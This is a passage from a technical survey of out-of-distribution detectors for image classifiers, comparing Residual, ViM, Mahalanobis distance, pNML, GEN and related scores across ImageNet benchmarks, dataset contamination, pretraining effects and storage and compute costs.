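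NuSA, the null-space test from *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, also divides the feature vector into two parts, but it bases the division on the classifier's weights. The two methods agree on the worked example because the feature with the smallest average square is also the one the classifier doesn't use. They would disagree if the third feature had been spread evenly between −3 and 3 in training. Its average square would then be 3, the highest of the three, so the principal subspace would include it. Residual would no longer detect H's deviation, but NuSA would still flag H.

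NuSA and Residual can be compared fairly directly on BiT because both set aside 1,048 of its 2,048 directions. NuSA does so because the classifier has 1,000 classes, and Residual because $D$ is 1,000. One remaining difference is that NuSA also divides by the length of the feature vector. On Textures, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.5% for NuSA and 97.7% for Residual, so most of Residual's performance there can be achieved without any training data. Residual was also better on iNaturalist.

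The original NuSA paper added the ratio to the training loss as well as using it at test time. In its main experiment, a small network learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and had to recognise the other five as outliers. Averaged over all 252 ways to choose the five classes, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors and lost to three, including one based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. The added loss term hardly affected classification accuracy. But the small network received its features from a WideResNet that had already trained on all ten classes, so part of the system had already seen the outlier classes. The loss is also puzzling, because minimising the ratio pushes training data towards the null space, yet a low ratio is taken as the sign of an outlier at test time.

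### Why plain PCA disappoints

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the main directions of a data set, subtracts the mean and keeps the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. After centring, a point's reconstruction error is the length of its component outside the span of these eigenvectors. Residual is also a reconstruction error, but with $o$ as the origin instead of the mean.

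One would expect the error to be larger for OOD inputs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that it often isn't. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 256 of 2,048 directions kept, the errors of ID images overlapped heavily with those of all four OOD sets. They explain this by writing the error as a product:

$$e = \|z-\mu\| \, \sin\theta$$

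Here $\mu$ is the mean training feature vector and $\theta$ is the angle between $z-\mu$ and the subspace. As expected, the angle is usually smaller for ID images, but these images also tend to lie further from the mean, and the two effects largely cancel. For example, an ID image at a distance of 20 and an angle of 30° has an error of 10, while an OOD image at a distance of 14 and an angle of 45° has an error of 9.9.

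This network's features are skewed, which could distort estimates of their variance, so Guan and colleagues also calculated bounds. Their lower bound on the average squared distance was 393 for ImageNet, while their upper bounds for the OOD sets ranged from 334 to 388. They do not explain why OOD features vary less.

Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of $z$, which gives a ratio $r$. In the example above, a similar division would leave 0.5 for the ID image and 0.71 for the OOD image. The ratio still separates real images only weakly, so they combine it with the energy score by multiplying:

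$$(1-r)\,\log\sum_c e^{l_c}$$

A low value suggests an OOD input. On ResNet-50, this raised the average AUROC from 86.2% for the energy score to 88.8% and lowered FPR95 from 58.4% to 49.5%. FPR95 fell much more on Textures (from 53.7% to 29.3%) than on Places (from 64.9% to 64.1%). Adding ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy, gave the best results, with an average AUROC of 95.8% compared with 93.0% for ReAct alone.

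Residual does not correct for length, so it is open to the same cancellation.

### How many directions to remove

Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones. They consider the number of classes a natural choice for $D$, since earlier work had represented each class by a single direction. If a network has fewer features than classes, they suggest setting $D$ to between one third and two thirds of the number of features. ViM's results changed little over a wide range of $D$. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses nearly the same rule, but with half the number of features for networks that have fewer than 768. Guan and colleagues keep far fewer directions, just enough to preserve about 90% of the feature signal, which meant 9 of 512 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10.

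In the worked example, setting $D = 3$ leaves no remainder, so every residual is 0. With $D = 1$, ordinary PCA keeps the line through the two class means. F is 2.8 away from that line, so the detector flags it. But the remainder now also contains a direction in which ordinary points have a standard deviation of 0.5, which raises the 95% threshold from 0.2 to just under 1. H's error is still 1, so it barely exceeds the threshold.

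### Three ways to weigh the same directions

The feature part of each method is a weighted sum of the input's squared deviations along a set of directions. For pNML this sum is the leverage, and for Residual it is the square of the score. In general the methods use slightly different sets of directions, but in the worked example they all use the three feature axes.

| Method | Deviation measured from | Weight of a direction | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 |
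|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | nearest class mean | 1 / variance within classes | 4 | 100 |
| pNML (leverage) | zero | 1 / total energy of the training set | 0.0044 | 1 |
| Residual | $o$ | 0 in the principal subspace, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Mahalanobis distance weighs the third feature 25 times as heavily as the first, and pNML weighs it 225 times as heavily. The ratio is larger for pNML because the energy of the first feature includes the gap between the two classes as well as the scatter within each. This is why F, which lies far out along the first feature, has a large Mahalanobis distance but a leverage of only 0.16. Residual goes further and ignores the first two features.

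Using weights of 0 and 1 avoids dividing by small eigenvalues. If the third feature had been constant in training, H's residual would still be 1, but its Mahalanobis distance computed with a pseudo-inverse would be 0.

The disadvantage of Residual is that it treats all the remaining directions alike. Suppose two of them have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.001. A deviation of 0.1 is ordinary in the first direction and a hundred standard deviations in the second, but it adds the same amount to the score in either.

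### ViM: the residual as an extra class

Residual can't detect M, and the energy score can't detect H. ViM combines them by giving the classifier an additional class that stands for "OOD". The logit of this class is the residual multiplied by a constant:

$$l_0 = \alpha \, \|R^\top(z-o)\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average maximum logit}}{\text{average residual}}$$

Both averages are over training images. The constant is needed because softmax is very sensitive to scale. In the worked example, the average residual is 0.08 and the average maximum logit is about 4, so $\alpha$ is about 50. Without this rescaling, the virtual class would get very little probability.

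The ViM score is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

$$v = \frac{e^{l_0}}{e^{l_0} + \sum_c e^{l_c}}$$

Dividing $v$ by $1-v$ cancels the denominator and leaves $e^{l_0}/\sum_c e^{l_c}$. The logarithm of this ratio is

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = \alpha\,\|R^\top(z-o)\| - \log\sum_c e^{l_c}$$

The left-hand side increases with $v$, so both versions rank inputs in the same order. The last term on the right, including its minus sign, is the energy score, so ViM is a weighted sum of the residual and the energy.

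Liu and colleagues instead multiply the residual by GEN. Rescaling either factor multiplies every product by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so this version needs no $\alpha$.

The table below lists all the scores for the four test points, with signs chosen so that a higher value means a point is more likely to be OOD. The last column shows which points each detector flags if its threshold accepts 95% of ID points and the features in each class are normally distributed.

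| Score | T, typical | H, hidden outlier | M, in between | F, distant | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (negative) | −0.982 | −0.982 | −0.5 | −0.999994 | M |
| Maximum logit (negative) | −4 | −4 | −2 | −12 | M |
| Energy | −4.02 | −4.02 | −2.69 | −12.00 | none |
| GEN | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.74 | 0.60 | M |
| KL matching | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.83 | 0.051 | M |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 100 | 8 | 64 | H, M, F |
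| pNML | 0.0013 | 0.099 | 0.0030 | 0.00003 | H |
| Residual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | H |
| ViM (log form) | −4.0 | 46.0 | −2.7 | −12.0 | H |
| GEN × Residual | 0 | 1.34 | 0 | 0 | H |

The energy score narrowly fails to flag M as OOD, since about 8% of ID points have a higher energy. ViM misses M by a wider margin, scoring it −2.7 against a threshold of about 6, because M's residual of exactly 0 makes up for its weak logits. F still looks like the most familiar point.

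Both combinations also flag the point (6, 0, 1), which pNML accepts because the prediction is so confident. The point's ViM score is 38 and its product of GEN and Residual is 0.60, each well above its threshold.

The example exaggerates how much the residual matters in ViM, because $\alpha$ matches the averages of the two terms but not how much they vary. With only one remaining direction, the residual of an ordinary point can range from 0 to about 0.2. If BiT's 1,048 remaining directions varied independently and equally, the residual of an ordinary image would stay within a few percent of its average, and differences between ordinary images would come almost entirely from the logits. Real features fall between these extremes, so the balance between the two terms differs from network to network. Wang and colleagues tried multiplying $\alpha$ by various factors on BiT and ViT and found that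 leaving it unchanged worked best overall.

### Results on BiT

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT with ImageNet-1K as ID data. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95. The rows are ordered by the average residual of the OOD images.

| OOD set | Average residual | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.5% / 75.0% | 76.8% / 80.4% | 85.7% / 65.0% | 89.3% / 55.7% |
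| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.8% / 73.4% | 80.6% / 67.9% | 83.1% / 64.3% | 91.5% / 44.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.6% / 96.4% | 81.6% / 65.5% | 80.4% / 70.1% | 83.9% / 61.5% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.1% / 73.9% | 97.7% / 11.2% | 97.3% / 14.1% | 98.9% / 4.7% |
| Average | | 78.5% / 79.7% | 84.1% / 56.2% | 86.6% / 53.3% | 90.9% / 41.5% |

ViM beats both of its components on every set, so each contributes something the other lacks. The larger a set's average residual, the better Residual does, by both measures. It does worst on iNaturalist, where the residuals are smallest. ViM is the best method tested on every set except iNaturalist, where KL matching reached 93.0% and ReAct 91.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that plants are hard for Residual because recognising them requires fine distinctions between classes, and Residual uses no information about classes.

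The energy score does especially badly on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fooled a classifier's softmax. Without that set, ViM's lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.9, with an average of 93.3% against 90.3% for the next best method, ReAct.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that about a fifth of the images in Textures show an ImageNet class. If those images scored like other ID images, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 90% and an FPR95 of about 19%. ViM's 98.9% and 4.7% are possible only if it also flags most of these mislabelled images as OOD. It evidently responds to the look of a close-up pattern, whether or not the object belongs to a known class. The benchmark counts these detections as successes, although they are false alarms by the usual definition of OOD.

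### Other networks

ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but its lead was often small. On ViT-B/16, it averaged 96.2%, against 96.0% for the Mahalanobis distance and 94.9% for the energy score. Residual alone reached 98.6% on iNaturalist with this network, so its weakness on that dataset depends on the network's features as well as the images. On DeiT, another transformer, ViM led by 0.2 points in AUROC, but even MSP had a lower FPR95 (66.4% against 70.0%).

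Other groups report weaker results for ViM. Using a ResNet-50 and partly different OOD datasets, Guan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 85.8% for ViM and 86.2% for the energy score. With the smaller MobileNet, the averages were 77.2% and 84.9%. With both networks, ViM scored much higher than the energy score on Textures and lower on the other three datasets. Those three include the scene datasets SUN and Places, which Wang and colleagues had left out because many of their images are indistinguishable from ID images.

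The figures for CIFAR-100 are harder to reconcile. Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 87.4% for ViM with a WideResNet-28-10. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, report 67.6% with the same architecture, and no more than 75.1% on any of the five OOD sets the two papers share. The networks come from separate training runs, and the implementations may use different values of $D$. A published figure for ViM is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another network with the same architecture.

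Multiplying the Residual score by GEN performs about as well as ViM. On BiT, Liu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 91.6% for the product and 90.5% for ViM in their own rerun. Most of the gain came from iNaturalist (92.3% against 89.4%) and OpenImage-O (91.8% against 90.0%). The product was also slightly better on DeiT and ResNet-50-D, and slightly worse on the other three networks. On SUN and Places, which neither method had been tuned on, it averaged about three points higher than ViM across the six classifiers.

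### Subspace methods of 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods treat the remainder differently. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, argue against giving all its directions the same weight. They replace the linear subspace with a small autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ID features and reconstruct them, and apply a Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. On five tests with medical images, the unweighted length of the error had an average AUROC of 81.6%, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 86.0%. In one of these tests, the ratio of OOD to ID error size was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

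If a linear subspace replaced the autoencoder, the MaRS score would be a marginal Mahalanobis distance restricted to the weaker directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested nearly the same score in 2020, and it worked as well as the full distance. The autoencoder seems to add little, since the linear Residual score already averaged 85.0% on the same medical tests. Adding uninformative logits to a good residual can evidently make detection much worse. ViM averaged only 57.4% with logits from a simple classifier trained on top of a general-purpose network, and MSP with the same classifier reached only 55.8%.

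In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) criticise ViM for measuring only the length of the remainder, in the same way for every class. Their method removes only one direction from the feature vector, the weight vector of the predicted class. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the remainder and its average direction over training images of that class. About 13 labelled images per class are enough to estimate these averages on ImageNet. The final score adds the cosine to the energy after rescaling both to the same mean and standard deviation on ID data, whereas ViM's $\alpha$ leaves the standard deviations unequal.

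CORE averaged 84.9% AUROC over five combinations of network and ID data, compared with 80.6% for the energy score, and ranked first in three. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the two parts fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular directions. This is somewhat overstated, because the remainder still affects the logits of the other classes and the two scores have a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40.

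Peng and colleagues start from a different detector, which measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature vector. Differences within the principal subspace are so large that they hide those in the remainder. Their method, D-KNN, therefore searches for neighbours in the two parts separately and rescales both distances before adding them. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD images, this cut FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%. The energy score has an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same digits in their own table, although they present the failure on such simple images as a general paradox of current detectors. On ImageNet, D-KNN improved the average FPR95 only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and did worse than the ordinary neighbour distance on Textures and ImageNet-O.

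A flat subspace may also be the wrong shape for the training features. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) first maps the features non-linearly and then applies PCA. The resulting reconstruction errors separate ID from OOD inputs much better than those of ordinary PCA. The mapping corresponds to a "Cosine-Gaussian" kernel, a measure of similarity between two feature vectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including this one. On fine-tuned Vision Transformers, for three of the four ID data sets, it was in the top group on OOD sets at a medium distance. Residual and ViM were among the leaders for far-OOD images. On the convolutional network VGG-13, reconstruction errors were rarely competitive, but fitting PCA only to the training images of the predicted class improved them in all 32 comparisons.

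*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) changes the network instead of the score. It trains the network on ID images and a set of outliers, and learns a separate subspace for each group. The loss pulls features towards their own group's subspace and penalises features that the other subspace reconstructs too well. This separates the two groups more clearly, but unlike Residual and ViM, it requires retraining and a collection of outliers.

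By contrast, *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ClaFR, that uses no training data. ClaFR takes the main directions of the classifier's weight matrix, enough to account for about 90% of the sum of its singular values (which measure how strongly the matrix responds to each direction). It then scales the feature vector to length 1 and measures how much of it lies in those directions. This is the NuSA ratio with the classifier's weakest directions left out. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ClaFR averaged an AUROC of 89.3% over five OOD sets, compared with 86.0% for the energy score and 83.6% for ViM. Some of the baseline figures look doubtful. For example, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 36.9% on SUN and 85.7% on Places, although both consist of scenes. But the ViM average is close to the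 85.8% that Guan and colleagues found with the same architecture, so on this network the weights alone may well give a better subspace than the training features.

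## What training statistics add, and what they require

Published results for the four detectors mostly come from different networks and test images, which makes them hard to compare. In the most direct comparison, from 2023, Liu and colleagues tested their own score, GEN, against all four on three convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and three transformers (DeiT, Swin and ViT-B/16). The ID images came from ImageNet-1K, and the OOD images came from OpenImage-O, iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-O. The table shows averages over all 24 combinations of network and OOD set.

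| Score | Uses training data | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Energy | no | 80.1% | 61.1% |
| Maximum logit | no | 81.9% | 57.8% |
| GEN | no | 85.7% | 54.5% |
| KL matching | yes | 85.1% | 55.1% |
| Mahalanobis | yes | 89.0% | 50.5% |
| pNML | yes | 87.0% | 45.4% |
| Residual | yes | 87.4% | 53.0% |
| ViM | yes | 90.5% | 44.3% |
| GEN × Residual | yes | 90.6% | 44.2% |

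All four detectors beat MSP, by between 3.5 and 7.4 points of AUROC. But GEN gains 4.2 points over MSP without any training data, so more than half of the Mahalanobis distance's lead over MSP is available from a better use of the softmax output. (Liu and colleagues chose GEN's two settings on these same test sets, which may flatter it slightly.)

KL matching does a little worse than GEN, although both use only the softmax output and KL matching also has a template of the usual prediction for each class. Its AUROC is higher on only one of the six networks, BiT (83.4% against 80.0%). On these networks, the templates helped less than GEN's formula, which is more sensitive to small probabilities. KL matching did beat MSP on all six, though not in the later ResNet-50 tests by Liang and colleagues.

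Feature statistics, by contrast, can add information that the softmax output lacks. Multiplying GEN by Residual gives an AUROC of 90.6%, about three points above Residual alone and five above GEN alone. The product outperforms both scores on each of the four OOD sets. Even a single number from the training features can help. ReAct raised GEN's average AUROC to 87.3% when its clipping threshold came from the training features, but only to 86.0% when the threshold came from the test image.

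The ranking also depends on the measure. Of the four detectors, the Mahalanobis distance has the highest AUROC, while pNML has by far the lowest FPR95. This is probably because the highest-scoring ID images set the FPR95 threshold, and pNML, unlike the Mahalanobis distance and Residual, usually gives a low score to any image the network classifies with complete confidence. BiT also strongly affects the FPR95 averages, because GEN does very badly on it (81.0%). Without BiT, the Mahalanobis distance would average 49.9% and GEN 49.2%.

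### Where the gain comes from

The averages hide large differences between the OOD sets. This table gives the AUROC for each set, averaged over the six networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.6% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 66.6% |
| GEN | 89.8% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 73.7% |
| KL matching | 89.0% | 92.4% | 86.1% | 72.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
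| pNML | 90.6% | 93.5% | 89.9% | 73.9% |
| Residual | 87.1% | 89.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| GEN × Residual | 92.2% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 82.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance and Residual outperform GEN only because of their results on Textures and ImageNet-O. Both datasets are questionable evidence because ImageNet-O is biased against softmax-based scores and the patterns in Textures look unusual even when they show an ImageNet class.

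On OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, which contain far fewer ID images, pNML is the only one of the four with a higher AUROC than GEN, by half a point. Its advantage is clearer in FPR95, which averages 36.6% on these two sets, against 42.3% for GEN. The product of GEN and Residual still beats GEN by 1.7 points of AUROC, although Residual alone is worse than GEN on both sets.

The gain also varies with the network. These are the AUROC values averaged over the four OOD sets, along with the number of features.

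| Network | Features | GEN | Energy | KL matching | Mahalanobis | pNML | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 2,048 | 80.0% | 77.4% | 83.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 81.3% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-50-D | 2,048 | 82.8% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| DeiT | 768 | 84.6% | 72.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Swin | 1,024 | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
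| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 94.3% | 94.9% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The Mahalanobis distance beats the better of GEN and energy by 4.6 to 6.5 points on the convolutional networks, but by only about 0.5 to 1 point on the transformers. On ViT-B/16, the energy score beats KL matching, pNML and Residual, and it also has a lower FPR95 (22.5%) than all three.

One would expect this if the statistics mainly recover information that the last layer discards. The three convolutional networks have at least twice as many features as classes, while the transformers have about as many features as classes, or fewer. But the pattern could have other causes, since there are only six networks and they also differ in training and accuracy.

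The gain disappears on two more scene datasets, SUN and Places, which were not used to choose the settings. Averaged over both datasets and all six networks, AUROC is 83.1% for MSP, 82.0% for KL matching, 80.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 77.0% for Residual. pNML has about the same AUROC as MSP, at 83.3%, but a lower FPR95 (61.6% against 66.9%).

Residual is a poor detector by itself here, but multiplying GEN by Residual raises the result from 83.9% for GEN alone to 86.7%. This is perhaps the best evidence in the study that training features contain useful information that the output lacks.

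### ID images among the OOD test images

Places is also an awkward test because some of its images show ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this in 59.5% of the images they checked from the commonly used selection. They distinguish between overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and ImageNet objects that happen to be in the picture, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky". Finding these incidental objects requires inspecting each image, because comparing class names can reveal only the overlapping categories.

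If the Places images with known objects scored like other ID images, no detector could exceed an AUROC of about 70% on Places. All four detectors and MSP exceed it in the GEN study, so they must be flagging many scenes that contain a known object, probably because the object is small or the view is unusually wide. Residual and the Mahalanobis distance may do poorly on Places partly because of how they score such scenes, so their results there are weaker evidence against feature statistics than they seem.

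Contamination can also make the difference between two detectors look smaller than it is. Suppose 57% of an OOD test set is really ID, and both detectors correctly accept 95% of those images. This adds 54 points to each detector's FPR95. If the detectors accept 20% and 40% of the true OOD images, their measured FPR95 is 63% and 71%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to less than 9.

Bitterwolf and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the ID images from their samples and retested a ViT. On Species, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs in which 57% of the images were ID, FPR95 fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 for MSP. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points, respectively. The advantage of the Mahalanobis distance on this network was therefore larger than it had appeared on the contaminated sets.

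Results on NINCO, the set they built from individually checked images, are therefore clearer. They report the FPR95 averaged over its 64 classes. With a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance, ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance clearly beat MSP. The relative version subtracts the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. The maximum logit and the energy score also improved considerably on MSP, while KL matching performed about as well as MSP.

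The Mahalanobis distance with this ViT was the best combination tested, but the distance often did worse with other networks. The relative Mahalanobis distance was more dependable, and was one of only two kinds of score that beat MSP fairly consistently. For every network but one, the best score used the feature vector.

An average over 64 classes hides some almost total failures. Even the best combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tends to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble bagels. Fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions, because a ViT trained on the larger set of ImageNet-21K classes correctly recognised 92% of the fur seals.

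More surprisingly, some detectors also failed on artificial images that any detector should flag. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 tests from such images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a detector as failing a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP flagged them all.

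A camera that fails or has its lens covered could produce images like these. A system that uses feature statistics could check for them separately with almost no extra computation. The results also show that a detector that does well on hard cases does not necessarily do well on easy ones.

### How pretraining changes the ranking

Many classifiers are first trained on a larger data set and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on ImageNet-1K. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) compares 296 vision transformers (ViTs) to find out how much this earlier training affects OOD detection. Of these, 222 were trained on labelled images from ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, and the rest started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

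Changing the pretraining data reversed the ranking of the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum logit. The best ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an FPR95 on NINCO below 30% with the Mahalanobis distance and between 45% and 60% with the maximum logit. After CLIP pretraining, the Mahalanobis distance often had an FPR95 above 90%. The maximum logit did best on those networks, followed closely by the energy score and KL matching.

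Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP arranges its features differently because its training compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Rescaling the features to equal length might help, but their study does not test this.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K and those that don't, so pretraining probably doesn't help just because the network has already seen some of the test objects. For every checkpoint in the 2024 study, the Mahalanobis distance worked better after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K than with pretraining alone.

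Detection with the Mahalanobis distance also depended heavily on small choices in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.01, most of the ImageNet-21K networks had an FPR95 near zero on the artificial images. With a rate of 0.03, they all failed that test, although their classification accuracy was similar or higher. Choosing a network by accuracy alone could therefore produce a detector that accepts pure noise. The maximum logit had an FPR95 near zero on these images at either learning rate.

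The training recipe matters for convolutional networks too. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Among networks with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2%, the more accurate ones tended to be better at OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so higher accuracy no longer helped and may have slightly harmed detection.

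The decline was large for ReAct, negligible for GEN and absent for KL matching. Krumpl and colleagues blame training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend images to prevent overfitting. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. They found that detectors based on feature geometry or statistics were more robust than those that rely on the output or on particular activations. They did not test pNML, and tested Residual only as part of ViM.

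### The systematic analysis of 2025

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network, the training method and the difficulty of the OOD images together. They posted their analysis in November 2025 and have extended it since. It covers 22 scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, pNML and Residual, but not KL matching.

The main experiments used a fine-tuned ViT and VGG-13 networks trained by three methods. The ID data were four sets of small images, with five copies of each model per ID set. The OOD sets fell into near, medium and far groups by their distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space.

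Their main measure also differs from AUROC. It estimates how often the system accepts an input and gives a wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds. The OOD tests leave out ID images that the network misclassifies, so flagging ordinary mistakes does not improve a score's results.

On VGG-13, the energy score was among the best for near-OOD images and shared the lead at medium distance with two scores based on feature geometry, CTM and fDBD. CTM compares the direction of the feature vector with the typical direction of a class, and fDBD estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes. CTM and fDBD also led for far-OOD images, along with a score based on nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis and Residual joined the leading group for far-OOD images only with one of the three training methods, which teaches the network to abstain when unsure.

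Feature statistics did much better on the fine-tuned ViTs. Residual was the single best score for 18% of the combinations of network and OOD set, ViM for 11% and pNML for 8%. Kernel PCA had the largest share, at 22%.

A large difference in neural collapse between the two kinds of network may explain this. One sign of collapse is that the last layer's weights for each class line up with the average features of that class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch, which is zero for perfect alignment, and found values between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the fine-tuned ViTs.

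They also tested 47 ImageNet classifiers, whose typical mismatch was between these two ranges. The Mahalanobis distance with feature vectors rescaled to equal length was the best of 21 scores in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the unscaled version. It was the best single choice for ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt, while fDBD was best for ResNet-50. On the small-image networks, the rescaled version also often beat the unscaled one, but it rarely reached the leading group.

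Since the best score depends on the features, one could measure collapse before choosing a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used VGG-13 to train a predictor that shortlists promising scores for a new network. On a ResNet-18, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the ideal choice than any fixed score did. On the ImageNet classifiers, a random shortlist of the same length was nearly as good. Measuring collapse may explain why detectors succeed or fail, but so far it helps little in choosing one for a large network.

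### When the training images all look alike

ImageNet and CIFAR contain many kinds of scene and object, but many practical classifiers learn from far more uniform data, such as satellite images from one sensor. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied eight such data sets, including collections of satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. They held back about a third of the classes in each as OOD data from the same domain, and took other OOD images from unrelated data sets.

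The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight data sets. All rows use a ResNet-50 except the last, which uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, without further training.

| Detector | Images from other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| ViM | 90.8% | 73.7% |
| Mahalanobis, teacher-guided training | 95.6% | 77.6% |
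| Mahalanobis on DINOv2 features | 99.6% | 62.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance improves on MSP by about ten points for images from other domains, but not for unfamiliar classes within the same domain. DINOv2 features that were not trained for the task show the same contrast in an extreme form. They detect images from other domains almost perfectly but are poor at distinguishing new classes from known ones.

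Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary training to characteristics that the training images share. If every image comes from the same sensor, the sensor's characteristics do not help to tell the classes apart, so the network can classify the images without representing them. In six of the eight data sets, the features varied in only about as many directions as there were training classes. An image from a different sensor may then produce features like those of the training images, because the network no longer responds to the difference.

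Their remedy is to train the network to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This keeps more directions in use and improves both columns of the table. It requires retraining but adds no computation at test time.

The results don't fully support the theoretical conclusion that the Mahalanobis distance also fails when neither ID nor OOD images have much energy outside the main directions. Yang and colleagues measured that energy in the six strongly collapsed data sets and found that it was higher for OOD images in 28 of 30 data splits. Even a small absolute difference can have a large effect on the Mahalanobis distance when it is divided by an even smaller variance. This would explain why the Mahalanobis distance does so much better than MSP on images from other domains.

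### What each detector requires

The next table lists the requirements for a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, where Residual's principal subspace has 1,000 dimensions. The number of images is the minimum needed to compute the score, and good estimates require many more.

| Detector | Class labels | Fewest images | Numbers stored | Multiplications per input | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
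| KL matching | no | one prediction per class | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | softmax output |
| Mahalanobis | yes | 3,048 | 6.2 million | 6.2 million | features |
| pNML | no | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 4.2 million | features, softmax output |
| Residual | no | 1,000 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | features, last-layer weights |

The Mahalanobis distance requires the most storage because it uses a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and 1,000 class means. At four bytes per number, these take up 25 megabytes, about a quarter of the size of a ResNet-50. The method needs at least 3,048 images because subtracting the 1,000 estimated means uses up 1,000 of the independent directions that the images supply, and inverting the matrix requires another 2,048.

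These methods also add little computation per input if they are implemented efficiently. A ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion multiplications for one image of ordinary size, and even the Mahalanobis distance adds less than 0.2% to that. However, a program that subtracts each of the 1,000 class means and multiplies each difference by the full matrix needs another 4.2 billion multiplications. It can avoid this by transforming the feature vector once, so that every direction has a variance of 1, and then measuring Euclidean distances to class means transformed in the same way.

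The largest computation is the single pass over the training images. For all of ImageNet, this takes about a third of the computation of one training epoch, because the network does not update its weights. Müller and Hein suspect that an earlier large comparison of ImageNet networks left out the feature-based scores because they require this pass. For someone who has the data, the pass is a modest amount of computation and is needed only once.

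### How many images are enough

A rough calculation for the Mahalanobis distance shows how the estimate improves with more data. Suppose the features are Gaussian, and an OOD input has the same scatter as ordinary inputs plus a fixed deviation that raises its average score (the squared distance) by $s$. With the true covariance, the scores of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, so the deviation raises the average score by $s/\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations.

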